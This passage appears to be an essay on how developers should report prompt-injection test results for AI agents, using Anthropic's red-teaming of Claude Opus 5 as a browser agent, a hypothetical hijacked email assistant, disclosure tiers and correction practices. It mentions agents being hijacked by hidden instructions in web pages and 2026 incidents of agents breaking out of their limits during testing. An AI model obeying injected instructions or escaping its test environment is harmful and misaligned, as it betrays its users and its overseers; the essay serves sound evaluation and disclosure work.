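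| Tester and funder | Anthropic, testing its own product | The red-teamers' employer and terms of pay |
| Limits | A warning that its attackers are stronger than most real ones | A clear statement that the zero doesn't apply with auto mode off or to other companies' products |

Anthropic does well on the items developers most often omit. It gives both units, describes the attacker and shows the results with and without safeguards side by side. The two most important gaps are how the red-teamers tested auto mode and how often it interrupts legitimate work. The zero result is much weaker evidence if the red-teamers only replayed attacks written against the bare model than if they spent days trying to get past auto mode. A buyer also can't tell whether auto mode is practical without knowing how often it interrupts legitimate work.

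Because the counts are missing, readers can't tell exactly how the published attempt-level rate of 3.70% without safeguards was calculated. No whole number of successes in 1,290 attempts gives that rate; 47 would give 3.64% and 48 would give 3.72%. Perhaps someone rounded the rate to 3.7% and later added a zero in a table, or perhaps the calculation left out a few runs. The difference is trivial here, but a count such as "48 of 1,290" would have avoided the ambiguity without taking more space.

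An advertiser might turn this result into "immune to prompt injection, 0% success". "Immune" claims too much, and "0%" has lost its conditions. A headline doesn't have room for all of them, but it can keep the most important ones:

> With auto mode on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test

This tells readers that a safeguard was on, that the result comes from one test, and that the developer ran it. A single sentence has room for the size of the test and the comparison:

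In Anthropic's July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, professional red-teamers' attacks failed in all 129 scenarios with auto mode on, but succeeded at least once in 11 of them with the added safeguards off.

A full paragraph can also give the uncertainty and the gaps:

> Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5 resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The agent ran in Claude Cowork and faced an attack in each of 129 scenarios that Anthropic built. With auto mode on, all ten attempts failed in every scenario. If the scenarios are a fair sample of similar ones, up to about 2.3% of those could still be vulnerable to this kind of attacker. With the added safeguards off and extended reasoning on, at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios. Anthropic doesn't say whether the attackers could adapt to auto mode. The result doesn't apply to Cowork with auto mode off, to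 products that other companies build on the model, or to new kinds of attack, and it isn't an estimate of how often customers are hijacked.

The paragraph has about 130 words and no technical notation. It would fit on the first page of a system card or below a chart in an advertisement.

### Does detail help attackers?

Publishing some of these details helps attackers. They can reuse a malicious text that still works, and they can learn to write another from a transcript of a successful attack. Most items on the list carry little risk, however. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had ten attempts per scenario or that a program judged the outcome.

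Developers can therefore publish in tiers. The public gets the configuration, the counts, the judge and the classes of attack. An independent reviewer gets the attack texts and transcripts, ideally after the developer has had time to fix the weakness. STREAM already works like this for biological weapons. Developers may leave sensitive details out of a model report without losing points if they give those details to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that party. They can also print a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out to show readers how hard it is.

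Keeping attacks secret also protects the test, since developers can train on published ones. In FedScoop's report on a chemistry benchmark, Max Fenkell of Scale AI makes the same argument for keeping government tests private. In July, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it withholds, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Tiered disclosure has weaknesses. The public has to trust a reviewer who may depend on the developer for access to the next model. The reviewer should say what they checked, because receiving the attack texts doesn't show that the attacks were any good. A small company may not find an institute willing to review its email assistant. Even a public summary can help an attacker a little. If a developer reports that most successful attacks involved shared calendars, attackers will start with calendars, so the developer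 may have to delay that detail until it has a fix.

### Does candour get punished?

Anthropic published a rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which led to a headline about a hijacked agent, while Google gave journalists no rate to quote for Gemini 3. A developer that cares about its reputation could reasonably conclude that it should publish less.

A common format would make omissions easier to see. If every system card had the same 13 lines, Google's would have had a blank where Anthropic's had a number. Evaluation Cards applies this idea to benchmarks in general, and treats an undocumented setup as a visible, measurable gap. A common format would also have made it harder to quote the 31.5% without the words "safeguards off", because those words would have been in the next cell.

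A common format reduces the penalty for candour but doesn't remove it, because "hijacked 31.5% of the time" still makes a more striking headline than "no figure given". It also doesn't make the tests equally hard. A developer that replayed last year's attacks would probably still report a lower rate than one that hired experts for a month, though readers who looked beyond the rate could see why.

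Developers would have a stronger reason to fill in the form if they lost business by leaving it blank. Large buyers could refuse to consider a product without a completed form, and a regulator could require one. Neither the voluntary NIST documents nor STREAM can make developers lose business in this way.

### Does anyone read long reports?

System cards can run to hundreds of pages, and a purchasing manager who wants to know about prompt injection may read one for only ten minutes. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) makes the related criticism that NIST's draft explains how to report qualified claims to technical readers but not to others who rely on them. Insurers, for example, already use evaluation data to price cover for companies that operate AI agents.

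An honest report should contain a short summary that must accompany the figure wherever the developer uses it, including in advertisements. The summary should include the tested product and its safeguards, the result as a count, the kind of attacker, the name of the tester and the most important gap. The one-sentence claim about Opus 5 contains all of these except the gap. The rest of the report can be as long as specialists need.

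A summary can also mislead through the choice of which result to include. Anthropic could choose the browser test with auto mode (0 of 129), while a competitor would choose the coding test without safeguards (13 of 40). Requiring the summary to include both the best and worst results, each with its configuration, would limit this. It might also tempt developers to drop their hardest tests, so the rule would work better if an outsider chose at least one test.

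A mandatory summary also cannot prevent others from shortening a claim, as The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 shows. It mostly helps readers who want to check a headline, because they can do so in thirty seconds instead of an hour.

### Correcting a result after publication

An honest report can still turn out to be wrong. A judge may have had a bug, or a safeguard may have been off when the testers thought it was on. Testers often find such errors months later, and what they can do about them depends on the records they kept.

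Suppose the maker of the email assistant learns in June that the mail filter was off during 100 of its 500 attempts. Those attempts covered ten scenarios, including the newsletter scenario, which had four of the six successes. If the log shows the configuration of every run, the maker can exclude the affected attempts. The other 400 include two successes, in 2 of 40 scenarios, so the attempt-level rate falls from 1.2% to 0.5% and the scenario-level rate from 6% to 5%. Without that record, the maker has to withdraw the entire result.

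Even with good records, the maker should publish the 0.5% only as a provisional figure and rerun the ten removed scenarios with the filter on. They included the hardest scenario, which might have broken even with the filter on. The rerun requires the old model version, the attack texts and the test environment, any of which may be gone by June.

A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. It would list the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and safeguard settings, and the location of the stored evidence. The network entry has to record actual access because in some of the 2026 incidents it differed from the access described in the prompt.

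The same commentary argues that contracts should cover defects found during someone else's test. The security firm Irregular, which ran test environments for several AI developers, said that the incidents its customers disclosed all came from a single problem in one evaluation scenario. A smaller customer of such a firm might never hear about the problem if its contract covered only its own test. The commentary therefore recommends one clause that requires the evaluator to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty setup, and another that lets a customer ask which of its past runs were affected.

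In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should preserve the model weights and test environment as needed for an investigation, and tell the public what happened as early as feasible when appropriate. The practices also include reporting near misses. They don't cover less visible errors, such as a miscounted success rate, although investigators would need many of the same records for both.

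A correction notice should give the old figure, the new figure, the reason for the change, the affected runs and the date. When OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's connector score from 0.963 to 1.000 between system cards, it added only a general note, so readers can't tell whether the model improved, the test changed or the original figure was wrong.

Some results are correct when reported but later go out of date. The Box Commons points out that NIST's draft treats evaluation as a single event and doesn't say what should trigger a new one. A report could name its own triggers, such as a new model version, a changed safeguard or a newly published class of attack. The email assistant's maker might state that its result applies to version 2.1 and expires when version 2.2 comes out.

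Corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original result. An old headline stays online, and a buyer may have copied the figure into a spreadsheet. Developers can limit the damage by giving each result an identifier and a date, keeping the old version available with a link to the correction, and notifying the customers they sent the figure to.

Keeping the records also creates risks. A complete archive of attack texts and transcripts is useful to criminals, and transcripts from realistic tests may contain private data. Developers therefore have to restrict access and decide how long to keep the archive. If they delete it after three months, they can't correct errors found later.
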